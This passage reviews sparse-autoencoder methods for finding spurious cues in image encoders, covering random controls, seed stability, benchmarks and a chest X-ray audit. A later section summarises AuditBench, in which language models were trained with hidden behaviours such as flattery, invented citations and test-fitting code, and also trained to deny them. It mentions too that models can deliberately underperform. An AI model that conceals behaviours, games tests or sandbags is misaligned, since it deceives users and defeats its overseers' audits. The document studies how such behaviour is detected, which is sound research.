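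*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) used harsher controls on the same language model. Shuffling a trained SAE's decoder directions among its latents left probing accuracy at 0.86 and interpretability at 0.79, since neither test uses the decoder. A fully random SAE with the same average number of active latents scored 0.74 on probing and 0.69 on interpretability. On the editing test, both controls scored 0.29, compared with 0.70 for the intact SAE. Korznikov and colleagues let the unfrozen half of the SAE adapt to the random half, which probably explains why their versions did much better at editing.

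A lead from a random latent can still be useful, since a reviewer who sees watermarked images at the top of its list has found a watermark. But the controls cast doubt on how much SAE training contributes, and a random dictionary that surfaced as many cues would take much less compute.

### Random controls on image encoders

Results for language models may not carry over to images, and the evidence from image encoders favours trained SAEs more clearly. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, trained SAEs on all 40 layers of a DINOv2 model. For each latent, they found the smallest category in WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings, that contained every ImageNet class that activated it. Their coverage score is the share of that category's ImageNet classes that activate the latent. A latent active on every type of whale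 and nothing else would score 1.

Of 491,520 SAE latents, 479 scored above 0.99, compared with 6 of 491,520 random vectors and none of DINOv2's own 61,440 coordinates. The SAE latents passed this threshold about 80 times as often as the random vectors, although fewer than one in a thousand did so. The score is imperfect because a latent active on a single class automatically gets 1. In layer 36, however, 90 latents exactly matched a category containing several classes, such as whales or woodwind instruments. These categories are ordinary visual concepts, and the hierarchy would not have a category for a watermark.

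SAEs with frozen, random decoder directions also did badly on DINOv2. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained SAEs with 3,072 latents on a late layer. Those with learned decoders left 4.5% of the variance unexplained with 76 active latents per patch vector, while those with random decoders left 10.7% unexplained with 389.

The comparison most relevant to rare artifacts is less encouraging. Korznikov and colleagues took Joseph and colleagues' SAEs for four layers of CLIP and visually compared latents active on fewer than 0.1% of images with those from untrained SAEs. Some trained latents in two of the layers showed clearer concepts, but many in the other two were ambiguous. Korznikov and colleagues report no scores for this comparison. None of these image studies tests whether random dictionaries can reveal spurious features.

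An auditor can run a random control cheaply, and it would help most when there are few images. Suppose the auditor ranks 16,384 latents by how well each separates eight images of one class from eight of another. A latent with random values separates them perfectly with probability

$$\frac{2}{\binom{16}{8}}=\frac{2}{12{,}870}\approx0.00016,$$

so if the latents were independent, two or three of them would do so by chance. With 20 images per class, the expected number falls below one in a million. Real latents are not independent, so repeating the ranking with a random dictionary would give a better idea of how high chance scores can get.

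### How many latents recur with another seed

Chanin reports that Paulo and Belrose retrained a language-model SAE with a different seed, which sets its random starting values, and found that only about 30% of features recurred. Such studies usually match the latents of the two SAEs one to one, choosing the pairs that make the decoder directions as similar as possible overall.

Similar directions are not enough, because two latents can write the same direction but be active on different parts of an image. Li therefore tested what happens when a latent is removed. For each encoder and layer, he trained five SAEs from different seeds on 4,000 photographs, sampled 128 latents from each and paired them with latents in the other four. He then removed a latent's contribution from every patch and recorded the change $\delta$ in the encoder's output. He did the same with its partner, which gave a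 change $\delta'$. The error for the pair, summed over 500 held-out images, is

$$\epsilon=\frac{\sum\lVert\delta'-\delta\rVert^2}{\sum\lVert\delta\rVert^2}.$$

A pair passes if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25, meaning the difference between the two changes is at most half the size of the first.

| Encoder and layer | Latents per SAE | Pairs that pass | Latents that pass in all four other SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
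| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% | 50 of 640 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% | 211 of 640 |
| DINOv2, layer 11 (used to develop the test) | 6,144 | 41% | Not reported |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% | 368 of 640 |

SigLIP is an image-text encoder similar to CLIP. No pair of latents passed when the second SAE had random decoder directions or when Li shuffled the partners among trained latents. Chance matches among thousands of directions therefore don't explain the latents that recur.

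In the last two rows of the table, halving the dictionary raised the pass rate from 41% to 70%. But in the toy watermark calculation, a small dictionary used all its latents for common content. An auditor looking for rare cues may therefore have to choose between a narrow SAE whose features mostly repeat and a wide one with enough latents to represent the watermark.

Feature splitting, where several latents in one SAE together play the role of a single latent in another, does not explain most of the failures. Li also tried to reproduce each latent's effect with a weighted combination of all the latents in the other SAE. Each of the three main settings had between 544 and 2,048 pairs with poorly matched directions, and the combination reproduced the effect for at most 11 of them. In most of these cases, the second SAE had no equivalent of the latent, either as a single latent or as a combination.

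The test is stricter than it needs to be for surfacing spurious features. A partner that responds to the same watermark but has a different effect when removed would fail, even though it would still reveal the watermark to a reviewer. However, every sampled latent was active on at least 8 of the 500 held-out images (1.6%), so the pass rates provide little evidence about the rarest latents, which may be less stable.

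### What a missed cue does to a clean audit

If an SAE trained with one seed reveals a watermark and an SAE trained with another seed does not, an auditor who used only the second would have reported no spurious cue. Both SAEs could also have missed other cues. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from how many animals they catch twice, and a similar method can estimate how many cues both SAEs missed. Suppose each SAE reveals ten spurious cues, and four appear in both. The second SAE then found 40% of the cues that the first found. If it also found 40% of all the cues, there are about 25 in total. The two SAEs together revealed 16, so about nine remain unseen. The true number is probably higher, because the estimate assumes that every cue is equally easy to find.

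The same reasoning limits what a single clean result is worth. Let $q$ be the probability that a training run produces a recognisable latent for a watermark that the encoder represents. An auditor who starts out thinking the watermark is as likely to be there as not, and then finds nothing in $n$ independent runs, should still believe it is there with probability

$$\frac{(1-q)^n}{1+(1-q)^n}.$$

If $q$ is 0.3, this probability is 41% after one run and 14% after five. If $q$ is 0.7, it falls to 23% after one run. The shares of recurring latents in the studies above make values of $q$ well below 1 plausible, although they aren't estimates of $q$. Training more SAEs helps less than the formula implies if every run misses the watermark for the same reason, such as a dictionary that is too narrow.

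PCA has no training seed, so running it again on the same activations gives the same components. This makes someone else's audit easier to check, but it does not mean that PCA finds more spurious features. PCA was the least stable method when Fel, Boutin and colleagues changed the sample of images.

### Dictionaries built to repeat

SAE researchers have responded by designing more stable dictionaries. Archetypal SAEs, which Fel and colleagues introduced in 2025, require every decoder direction to be a weighted average of real activations:

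$$d_j=\sum_i\alpha_{ij}x_i,\qquad \alpha_{ij}\geq0,\quad \sum_i\alpha_{ij}=1.$$

This constraint keeps the dictionary within the region that the data occupies and leaves less room for arbitrary directions, but it doesn't necessarily exclude rare artifacts. In the toy watermark example, averaging many watermarked activations cancels the ordinary content and leaves the watermark's direction. Li reports that Brzozowski and Chung traced the stability of Archetypal SAEs to how they are initialised and to the metric used to score them, so the constraint itself may explain less of that stability.

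Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, instead replace the encoder. An ordinary SAE computes its latent values in one step, which is fast but often gives values that are not the best for the current dictionary. Their method, ConSDL, solves a separate problem for each activation $x$,

$$\min_{a\geq0}\ \tfrac12\lVert x-Wa-b\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert a\rVert_1,$$

where the columns of $W$ are the dictionary directions. It then recalculates the nonzero values without the penalty, which had made them too small, and updates the dictionary. A further term discourages two latents that are active together from pointing in similar directions.

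Choi and colleagues compared ConSDL with six types of SAE on CLIP, DINOv2 and two language models, using three seeds for each configuration. ConSDL's matched directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.84, which is 17.6% above the SAEs' average but only 1.9% above the best SAE's. Its advantage over the best SAE was larger for the latents' activation values, whose correlation was 0.78, or 13.3% higher. On CLIP with 12,288 latents, about 9,000 ConSDL latents had an average similarity above 0.7 to their matches in the other runs, compared with about 4,000 for a ReLU SAE.

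Duplicate features can also raise a stability score. Without the term that discourages similar directions, ConSDL's similarity across seeds on CLIP was higher (0.85 instead of 0.78), but 5,564 of its latents were duplicates. An auditor would have spent much of their inspection time on features they had already seen.

ConSDL's greater stability did not consistently improve how well its latents matched known classes. Choi and colleagues measured how well the best single latent identified each class in six image datasets. On CLIP, average precision was 0.52 for ConSDL and 0.48 for the ReLU SAE, but on DINOv2 it was 0.44 for ConSDL and 0.45 for the ReLU SAE. ConSDL also takes longer to train, and its latents are often more specific. The ReLU SAE had one latent for beer bottles, while ConSDL had several, for features such as bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses. More specific latents might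 isolate an unusual artifact, but they also give the reviewer more to inspect.

In Choi and colleagues' synthetic tests, methods that learned more consistent features across seeds also recovered more of the true dictionary, with a correlation of 0.90. This supports using stability as a guide when the true dictionary is unknown, but stable features can still be wrong because SAEs that share a bias can make the same mistake with every seed.

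### A benchmark for removing spurious correlations

To know whether a new architecture is better, researchers need tests that rank dictionaries correctly. SAEBench, a widely used set of tests for language-model SAEs, includes one called spurious correlation removal. Its name makes it look like the ideal test for this purpose, but it measures the removal of a known feature and requires labels for that feature. It works as follows:

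1. Choose a target, such as a person's profession, and a spurious feature, such as gender.
2. Train a biased probe for the target on texts in which the two always go together, so that it can use either.
3. Find the $N$ latents whose average values differ most between texts with and without the spurious feature, and set them to zero.
4. Test the probe on texts in which profession and gender are independent.

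If $A$ stands for accuracy on these balanced texts, the score is

$$\frac{A_{\text{edited}}-A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{unbiased}}-A_{\text{biased}}},$$

where the unbiased probe had balanced training data. If the biased probe is right 60% of the time, the unbiased one 90% and the edited one 66%, the score is 0.2.

Chanin tested whether this score tracks the quality of an SAE. It does at least distinguish a trained SAE from a broken one. With $N=10$, a trained SAE scored 0.208, while the version with a shuffled decoder and the fully random SAE both scored about zero. Sparse probing did worse on this test, since shuffling the decoder made no difference to its results.

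Ranking trained SAEs is harder. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on synthetic data with known features and measured how closely each dictionary matched them. The rank correlation between this match and the benchmark score was 0.65 when the test deleted 10 latents, but −0.15 with 100 and −0.64 with 500, so better dictionaries tended to score worse when more latents were deleted. Even with 10 deletions, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than a dictionary built from the true features.

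A likely reason is that a perfect dictionary represents the spurious feature with only one or two latents, so a test that deletes ten also deletes several that represent something else. A messier dictionary that spreads the feature over ten latents would lose less unrelated information. This problem could also affect the Waterbirds and CelebA experiments on CLIP, where Joseph and colleagues selected latents by a similar difference in averages. However, they tuned the threshold on validation images instead of fixing the number of deletions, which should reduce the problem.

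The score was also unreliable when Chanin followed four SAEs as they trained on real Gemma-2-2B activations from 1.5 billion tokens of text. With 10 deletions, the score fell during training for two of the four SAEs, and with 500 it fell for all of them. It was so noisy that two SAEs tested once each would have to differ by 0.031 with 10 deletions, or 0.086 with 500, before one could reliably be called better.

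Chanin recommends abandoning this test and a related one that measures whether deleting latents damages one class's probe more than the others. The most reliable alternative was sparse probing on 113 datasets, although it was poor at distinguishing variants of the same architecture. Part of the difficulty is that SAEs can score well even when their directions are inaccurate. In the synthetic version, nearly every SAE detected single features with more than 99% accuracy using 16 latents, even though the average similarity between an SAE's directions and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. All these results come from text or synthetic data, so they don't directly rank SAEs for images.

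### Human judgement and annotations for images

Evaluations of vision SAEs have a similar problem. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) adapted the interpretability test from language models to images and checked the result in a user study. They trained SAEs on patch vectors, divided each image into a grid and used a model to caption every cell. For each latent they examined, they chose the ten images with the highest average activation. They gave a language model the captions and activation values for five of these and had it propose a concept. A language model then used the concept and the captions to predict the activations in the other five images and in five random ones. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

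They applied this to three image datasets (birds, 100 ImageNet classes and Caltech101) and three encoders, including DINOv2 and SigLIP. They also computed the usual measures, such as reconstruction quality, sparsity, how similar the dictionary's directions are to each other, and a separate score for whether a latent represents a single concept. These measures did not correlate with each other or with the new score. An auditor therefore cannot expect the SAE with the lowest reconstruction error to have latents that are easier to understand.

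The captions limit how well this test works for spurious features. If a captioning model describes a patch as "lung tissue" and omits the scanner's texture, the language model can't identify a latent for that texture. The latent would get a low score even if a radiologist recognised the pattern immediately. Inspecting only high-scoring latents could therefore miss the cues that are hardest to put into words.

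Annotations have a related gap, because they cover only what someone chose to label. Li wanted to test whether latents that recur across seeds also keep the same name, but too few latents could be named from the available object annotations. Klotz and colleagues combine concept annotations with controlled changes to images. Controlled changes are better suited to spurious features, because researchers can add a watermark to a chosen share of images and know which latents should respond.

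### What checking every lead can fix

SAE supporters can reply that an audit does not need a perfect dictionary. According to Peng and colleagues' argument, a reviewer can check each lead without relying on the latent, so a false lead wastes only time. For example, Dreyer and colleagues' result on redness and melanoma would still hold even if no other seed produced a latent for red backgrounds.

The reply works well for the cues an auditor finds. Looking at a latent's top images takes under a minute, but testing whether the model relies on the cue may require edited images or new photographs. With a fixed budget, each false lead takes the place of another candidate. Checking also can't reveal a watermark that has no latent. Training another SAE or running PCA or k-means on the same activations might reveal it, since these don't depend on the original training run.

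## What a label-free audit can and cannot establish

Most experiments on spurious features test one stage of an audit. Fel and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire ran a full audit on chest X-rays, from an SAE to a corrected pneumothorax classifier. They used a language model to flag latents that looked suspicious. In several cases, the corrected classifier matched or outperformed one trained on balanced data. That would be a strong result for SAEs if the latents were responsible for it.

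### From 12,288 latents to a corrected classifier

The 1,152 training images came from CheXpert, one per patient. Half showed both a pneumothorax and a chest drain and half showed neither, so the drain predicted the disease perfectly. The validation and test sets each had 100 patients, 25 for each combination of disease and drain. The researchers used RAD-DINO, an encoder for chest X-rays, without changing it. They averaged its patch vectors into one vector of 768 coordinates per image and trained a linear classifier on those averages.

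The audit and the correction took seven steps:

1. Train a TopK SAE with 12,288 latents, 64 of them active per patch, on RAD-DINO's patch vectors.
2. Take each latent's highest value in each training image and compute how well it separates the two disease classes. Keep the 120 latents with the largest $|\text{AUC}-0.5|$.
3. For each of these, show the language model Claude Opus 5.5 the five training X-rays on which the latent is most active, with the active patches highlighted. Ask for a short description and a score from 0 to 10.
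4. Keep the latents that score at least 8.
5. Rank a pool of 600 X-rays by how active the kept latents are. Within each disease class, pair the top 40% with the bottom 40%, which gives 240 pairs.
6. Average the differences within the pairs to get one direction. Add the leading principal directions of what remains of those differences, to make a subspace of up to about eight dimensions.
7. Train the classifier again with a penalty on its dependence on that subspace.

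The researchers tried two prompts in step 3. In the first, they told the reviewer that every pneumothorax patient in the training data had a drain, and asked whether a latent marked a tube, drain, catheter or line. The reviewer kept 24 latents. In the second, they asked only whether a latent marked a spurious cue, without mentioning drains. The reviewer kept 38 latents, including 18 of the first 24. Besides tubes, these latents responded to ECG leads, text on the film and the borders of the image.

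With the second prompt, a reviewer who did not know about the drains picked them out of 120 candidates, which is a real example of surfacing. The subspaces from the two prompts worked about equally well. But the second prompt helped the reviewer by naming medical devices, image borders, burned-in text and patient positioning as possible spurious cues, all of which are common in radiology. Nobody could write such a useful list for a type of image with no known history of these problems.

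### A result that depends on a few patients

With ordinary training, worst-group accuracy was 33.3%. The same classifier trained on balanced data reached 56.0%, and the subspaces from the AI reviewer matched or exceeded that in several cases. Each group in the test set has 25 patients, so one patient is worth 4 percentage points. The standard error of an accuracy near 56% is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.56\times0.44}{25}}\approx0.10,$$

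or about 10 points. The whole difference between ordinary and balanced training amounts to fewer than six patients. Testing the classifiers on the same patients makes comparisons between them somewhat more precise than this error suggests, but a lead of one or two patients over balanced training still means little. The reported figures average three training runs, which reduces the randomness of training but leaves the same 100 test patients.

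Choosing the worst of four small groups also lowers the score. A classifier with a true accuracy of 66% in every group would score about 56% in its worst group on average, because of chance variation. By the same estimate, guessing would score about 40%. So 56% is better than it looks for a two-class task, but it is a modest standard to match.

Fel and colleagues tried several forms of the penalty with each reviewer's subspace, which made it more likely that a result would exceed 56% by chance. They chose the settings on the validation set rather than the test set, but the validation groups are equally small, so that choice was noisy too.

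A detector, not a radiologist, supplied the drain labels. If it missed some drains, a few patients with drains were counted as undrained, and even two such errors would matter in a group of 25.

### How much the latents contributed

Eight-dimensional subspaces did better than single directions, including when the researchers built them from pairs annotated for drains, so part of the gain does not come from the SAE. The main comparison uses only a single direction for the annotated pairs, while the researchers tuned the dimension of the reviewer subspaces. A fairer comparison would give both the same number of dimensions.

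PCA also supplies most of the subspace. At eight dimensions, one direction is the average difference between the pairs and the other seven are principal directions. The two images in a pair come from different patients and match only in their disease label. If they are otherwise unrelated, then

$$\operatorname{Cov}(z^+-z^-)=\operatorname{Cov}(z^+)+\operatorname{Cov}(z^-),$$

where $z^+$ and $z^-$ are the vectors of the high-ranked and the low-ranked image. The leading directions of this sum are those in which chest X-rays vary most, perhaps because of body size, exposure or position. Penalising them could help a classifier trained on 1,152 images even if the latents had found nothing. Fel and colleagues suggest two other explanations, that drains vary in side and course, or that the reviewers found several cues confounded with the disease.

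The overlap with the annotated direction is better evidence that the SAE found the drains. When the researchers projected that direction onto the reviewers' subspaces, it kept 98% of its length. A random subspace with eight of 768 dimensions would keep about 10%. High-variance directions might account for some of the overlap, and repeating steps 5 to 7 with random pairs would show how much.

The experiment did not test principal components, clusters, raw neurons or random directions in place of the latents. Any of them would fit into the same procedure. For example, steps 2 to 4 could be applied unchanged to RAD-DINO's 768 coordinates or its principal components, and would still take 120 requests. PCA might do well because half of the training images contained a drain, whereas the toy watermark needed to appear in only about 13% of images for PCA to rank it first. However, drains fill few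 patches, which could favour the SAE. The experiment therefore shows that SAE latents can support such an audit, but not that they are necessary for one.

### Labels used at each stage

Fel and colleagues ranked and reviewed the latents without drain annotations, but the later steps in building the subspaces depended on them in ways that are easy to miss. The paper nonetheless presents the subspaces as built without these annotations.

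| Stage | Disease labels | Drain labels |
|---|---|---|
| Training the SAE | No | No |
| Choosing 120 latents | Yes | No |
| AI review | No, but the prompt names the disease | No, but one prompt names the drain |
| Pairing the 600 images | Yes | Yes, to balance the pool |
| Choosing the dimension and other settings | Yes | Yes, for worst-group accuracy |
| Final test | Yes | Yes |

The pool of 600 contained 150 images for each combination of disease and drain. That balance matters because both images in a pair come from the same disease class. In the 1,152 training images, every patient with a pneumothorax has a drain and none of the others do, so no such pair could include one image with a drain and one without.

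An ordinary hospital sample would fall between these extremes. In the test set of Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, 80% of the pneumothorax images showed a drain. At that rate, 60 of 300 pneumothorax images would show no drain. Even with a perfect ranking, half of the bottom 120 images would then show a drain, and the contrast within that class would be half as strong. The method might still work on such a sample, but the experiment doesn't test this.

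The search for spurious features was label-free in that it used only task labels, but the correction also relied on drain labels for the balanced pool. Anyone who had those labels could also have trained the classifier directly on the pool's 600 images. This limits the claim about removing the drain more than the claim about finding it.

### When no task is fixed

The developer of a general-purpose encoder can complete only the first stage in the table. Without disease labels, the developer cannot produce the ranking by class, and the question in step 3 is meaningless because a cue is spurious only for a particular task.

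An auditor could still ask the reviewer to describe each latent and sort it into a category such as device, border, text or anatomy. Users could consult this inventory of what the encoder represents once they had a task. The auditor would need to inspect the latents in some other order, such as by how often or how strongly they activate. If the images come with a record of the hospital or scanner, the auditor could also rank latents by how well they separate the sources. The auditor could reasonably suspect that a latent that identifies a hospital is a spurious feature for any disease more common there.

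Reliance on a feature is harder to assess without a task, because the encoder alone makes no prediction. Kauffmann and colleagues come closest to assessing it by tracing what makes two images similar to the encoder, but a later classifier may not use those features.

### Why an empty result does not clear a model

Ranking latents by how well they separate two classes always produces a list of candidates. Even if none of the 12,288 latents were related to pneumothorax, with 576 images per class about 1% of them would have an AUC below 0.456 or above 0.544 by chance, enough to fill a list of 120. An audit finds no spurious cue only when the reviewer rejects every candidate, so the strength of that evidence depends on how reliably a real cue would have reached the reviewer and been recognised.

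An audit reports a spurious cue only if the encoder represents it, the SAE has a latent for it (which can depend on the random seed), the latent is on the list for review, and the reviewer scores it highly. If the last three conditions have probabilities of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.75, the audit has only a 42% chance of reporting a cue that the encoder represents.

The first two of those numbers are invented, but the third is the share of the 24 tube latents that the reviewer also kept when using the general prompt. Some of the six it dropped may not have responded to tubes. Dropping them did no harm because many other latents also responded to tubes, but the audit would miss a subtler cue if the reviewer dropped the only latent that responded to it.

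The prompt can also rule out whole types of cue. The general prompt listed ribs, spine, heart border and diaphragm as unlikely shortcuts and included an instruction to score ordinary anatomy near the middle of the scale. A latent for anatomy that differs between men and women would probably score about 5 and miss the threshold of 8, even if the classifier used it as a substitute for the disease. A diffuse change in exposure could also miss the threshold, because the reviewer had to judge only the highlighted patches, which might cover the whole image or follow no visible structure.

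An auditor can measure these losses by planting cues. For example, the auditor could add 20 different marks to some of the images of one class, at realistic sizes and rates, and run the full audit without telling the reviewer. If the audit recovered all 20, the data would still be consistent, at the 95% level, with a miss rate of

$$1-0.05^{1/20}\approx0.14.$$

If that audit then found nothing, that would be fair evidence that the images don't contain marks like the planted ones at similar rates. It would be much weaker evidence about scanner texture or anatomy, because the planted marks don't resemble them.

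For the same reason, a clean audit can't replace a test on patients from another hospital. Phuntsho and colleagues could confirm such a test in only a minority of studies. Even this test will expose a spurious feature only if the feature is less closely tied to the disease at the other hospital.

### From a surfaced feature to reliance

Some of the 38 latents the reviewer flagged may not matter to the classifier. Any SAE trained on X-rays is likely to have latents for text and borders, and a reviewer would call these spurious whether or not they predicted the disease. Giving the reviewer 120 randomly chosen latents would be one way to check. If it also flagged about a third of those, the share it flagged in the experiment would reflect what is common in X-rays rather than what is wrong with this classifier.

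The correction doesn't show which cues mattered either. The groups in the test set differ in whether they have a drain, so the results don't isolate the effect of ECG leads or borders. The penalty covered all the reviewer's cues together, so the improvement might have come entirely from the drains.

With a linear classifier, the first test of reliance takes almost no work. If the score is $s(z)=\langle w,z\rangle+b$ and a cue moves the activation by an amount $a$ along the direction $v$, then

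$$s(z+av)-s(z)=a\langle w,v\rangle.$$

The auditor can compute this for all 38 latents at once and set aside those with a negligible effect. However, the result's reliability depends on the direction $v$. If $v$ mixes the drain with the collapsed lung, a large effect may be legitimate.

Changing the image avoids that problem. Fel and colleagues did this with photographs of golf balls, using DINOv3 and an SAE with only 300 latents, one of which responded to watermarks. They trained one classifier to rely on the watermark when there was one and on the ball otherwise, and another to always rely on the ball. They then masked either the watermark or the ball. Because covering any part of an image can lower the score, they compared the effect with that of masking an equal area elsewhere in the photograph.

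On photographs with a watermark, masking the watermark lowered the first classifier's golf-ball score by about 33%, while masking the ball lowered it by about 6%. The second classifier's score did not fall when the watermark was masked, but fell by about 50% when the ball was. The researchers had chosen what each classifier should rely on, so they could also check the masking test itself, and both results were as expected. An auditor could mask ECG leads or film borders in the same way. Masking a drain is riskier because the mask may also cover the edge of the collapsed lung.

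### Audits of language models with planted behaviours

Researchers who audit language models have tested tools on planted problems. In an exercise by Marks and colleagues (2025), three of four teams found an objective that the organisers had hidden in a model. The number of successful teams doesn't by itself show how much SAEs helped. The same people also can't repeat such an exercise once they know the answer.

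In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the exercise repeatable by replacing the people with an AI investigator. They trained 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or inventing citations. They also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour. The investigator could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one other tool. It ended each run with ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. The researchers ran it 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

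With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. They used a second language model to write many varied prompts, such as unfinished texts for the audited model to continue, and returned all the results to the investigator. Without the second model, the same techniques did no better than chat. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model.

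SAEs did help in one case that Sheshadri and colleagues describe in detail. The hidden behaviour was scepticism towards laws on AI, and the investigator found it in 1 of 16 runs with chat and in 8 of 16 with an SAE. Latents for AI governance and criticism of government led the investigator to ask about AI policy. Three other tools did better, with 14, 15 and 15 successes.

In another case, the SAE found a relevant latent but the investigator failed to use it. The model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that fitted only the test cases, and one latent responded to the input and output formats of programming contests. The investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. A tool can produce good evidence in a separate test without improving the audit, because the investigator ignores the evidence,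 gets distracted by noise or cannot form the right hypothesis from it.

The low ranking of SAEs should carry over to images only in part, for three reasons:

- The best rival tools worked by getting the model to produce text. CLIP and DINO encoders don't write anything, so an auditor cannot use these tools on them. Even for language models, outputs may not be enough. Taylor and colleagues (2025) found that they did not suffice to identify models that deliberately underperformed.
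- The SAE probably had few latents for the planted behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues used a published SAE for Llama 3.3 70B and planted the behaviours by training the model further. An auditor of an image encoder would normally train the SAE on the encoder under review.
- The SAE tool read activations from 50 general prompts, which might never trigger a hidden behaviour. In a set of X-rays with drains, the cue is already present in the images.

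The gap between showing a reviewer evidence and the reviewer using it is more likely to occur in other settings. It was small in the chest X-ray experiment because the reviewer only had to recognise a tube in highlighted patches. It would be larger for a cue spread over several latents, each showing part of it.

Success also depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Average success across tools was 51.3% on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. The difference came from whether the models had learned from documents describing the behaviour or from example conversations, and from how the researchers had trained them not to confess. On the hardest type, 9 of 12 tools did worse than chat alone. Planted watermarks could similarly mislead auditors of image encoders if they were easier to find than the cues that arise in real data.

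### What an audit costs

Fel and colleagues report no training times or prices, but the formulas allow a rough comparison for an encoder with 768 coordinates. The table gives the number of multiplications per patch vector in one pass through the data, after the encoder has run. For PCA, these are the multiplications used to build the covariance matrix.

| Method | Multiplications per patch | Candidates |
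|---|---|---|
| k-means, 20 clusters | 15,000 | 20 |
| PCA | 0.6 million | 1,536 (both ends of each component) |
| k-means, 12,288 clusters | 9.4 million | 12,288 |
| SAE, 12,288 latents | 9.4 million for the encoder | 12,288 |

One pass with the SAE takes about 16 times as much arithmetic as PCA. K-means takes less computation than the SAE only if it has fewer clusters than the SAE has latents. SAE training and k-means also usually need repeated passes, whereas PCA needs one pass and a final calculation on a small matrix. An SAE also has more settings to tune. All the methods require running the encoder on the images.

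Inspecting candidates can take more resources than training, and the amount doesn't depend on which method produced them. Each prompt in the X-ray experiment took 120 requests to a language model, each with five images. Describing the whole dictionary would take 12,288 requests, about as many as 102 audits of that size. A developer who expects many people to reuse an encoder might still find this worthwhile, since the descriptions would be useful for every later task.

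Human reviewers face the same trade-off. Neuhaus and colleagues' first reviewer went through 10,000 principal components in 13 hours. At that speed, a short list of 120 latents would take about nine minutes and the full dictionary about 16 hours. A radiologist who spent a minute on each latent would need two hours for the short list and more than 200 hours for the full dictionary.

Auditors who reuse a published SAE don't have to train one, but they still have to make its output usable. Sheshadri and colleagues had to add several filters, developed on 12 of their models, because the raw lists of latents were too long and noisy for the investigator. A published SAE may also lack specialised features. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports that SAEs trained on medical text had more specific and more interpretable medical features than GemmaScope, a published collection of SAEs for the Gemma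 2 language models. That evidence concerns text, but an SAE trained on ordinary photographs is also unlikely to have learned a latent for a chest drain. If many auditors rely on the same published SAE, their audits will all miss any cue it has no latent for.

Labeling a cue takes fairly little work once someone has named it. For the Waterbirds correction, Fel and colleagues estimated the background direction from 64 birds, each pictured on both land and water. Rare combinations are harder to collect in medicine, where researchers can't choose to image the same patient with and without the treatment. The chest X-ray experiment used 200 images of a pneumothorax without a drain in total, across the balanced pool, the validation set and the test set.
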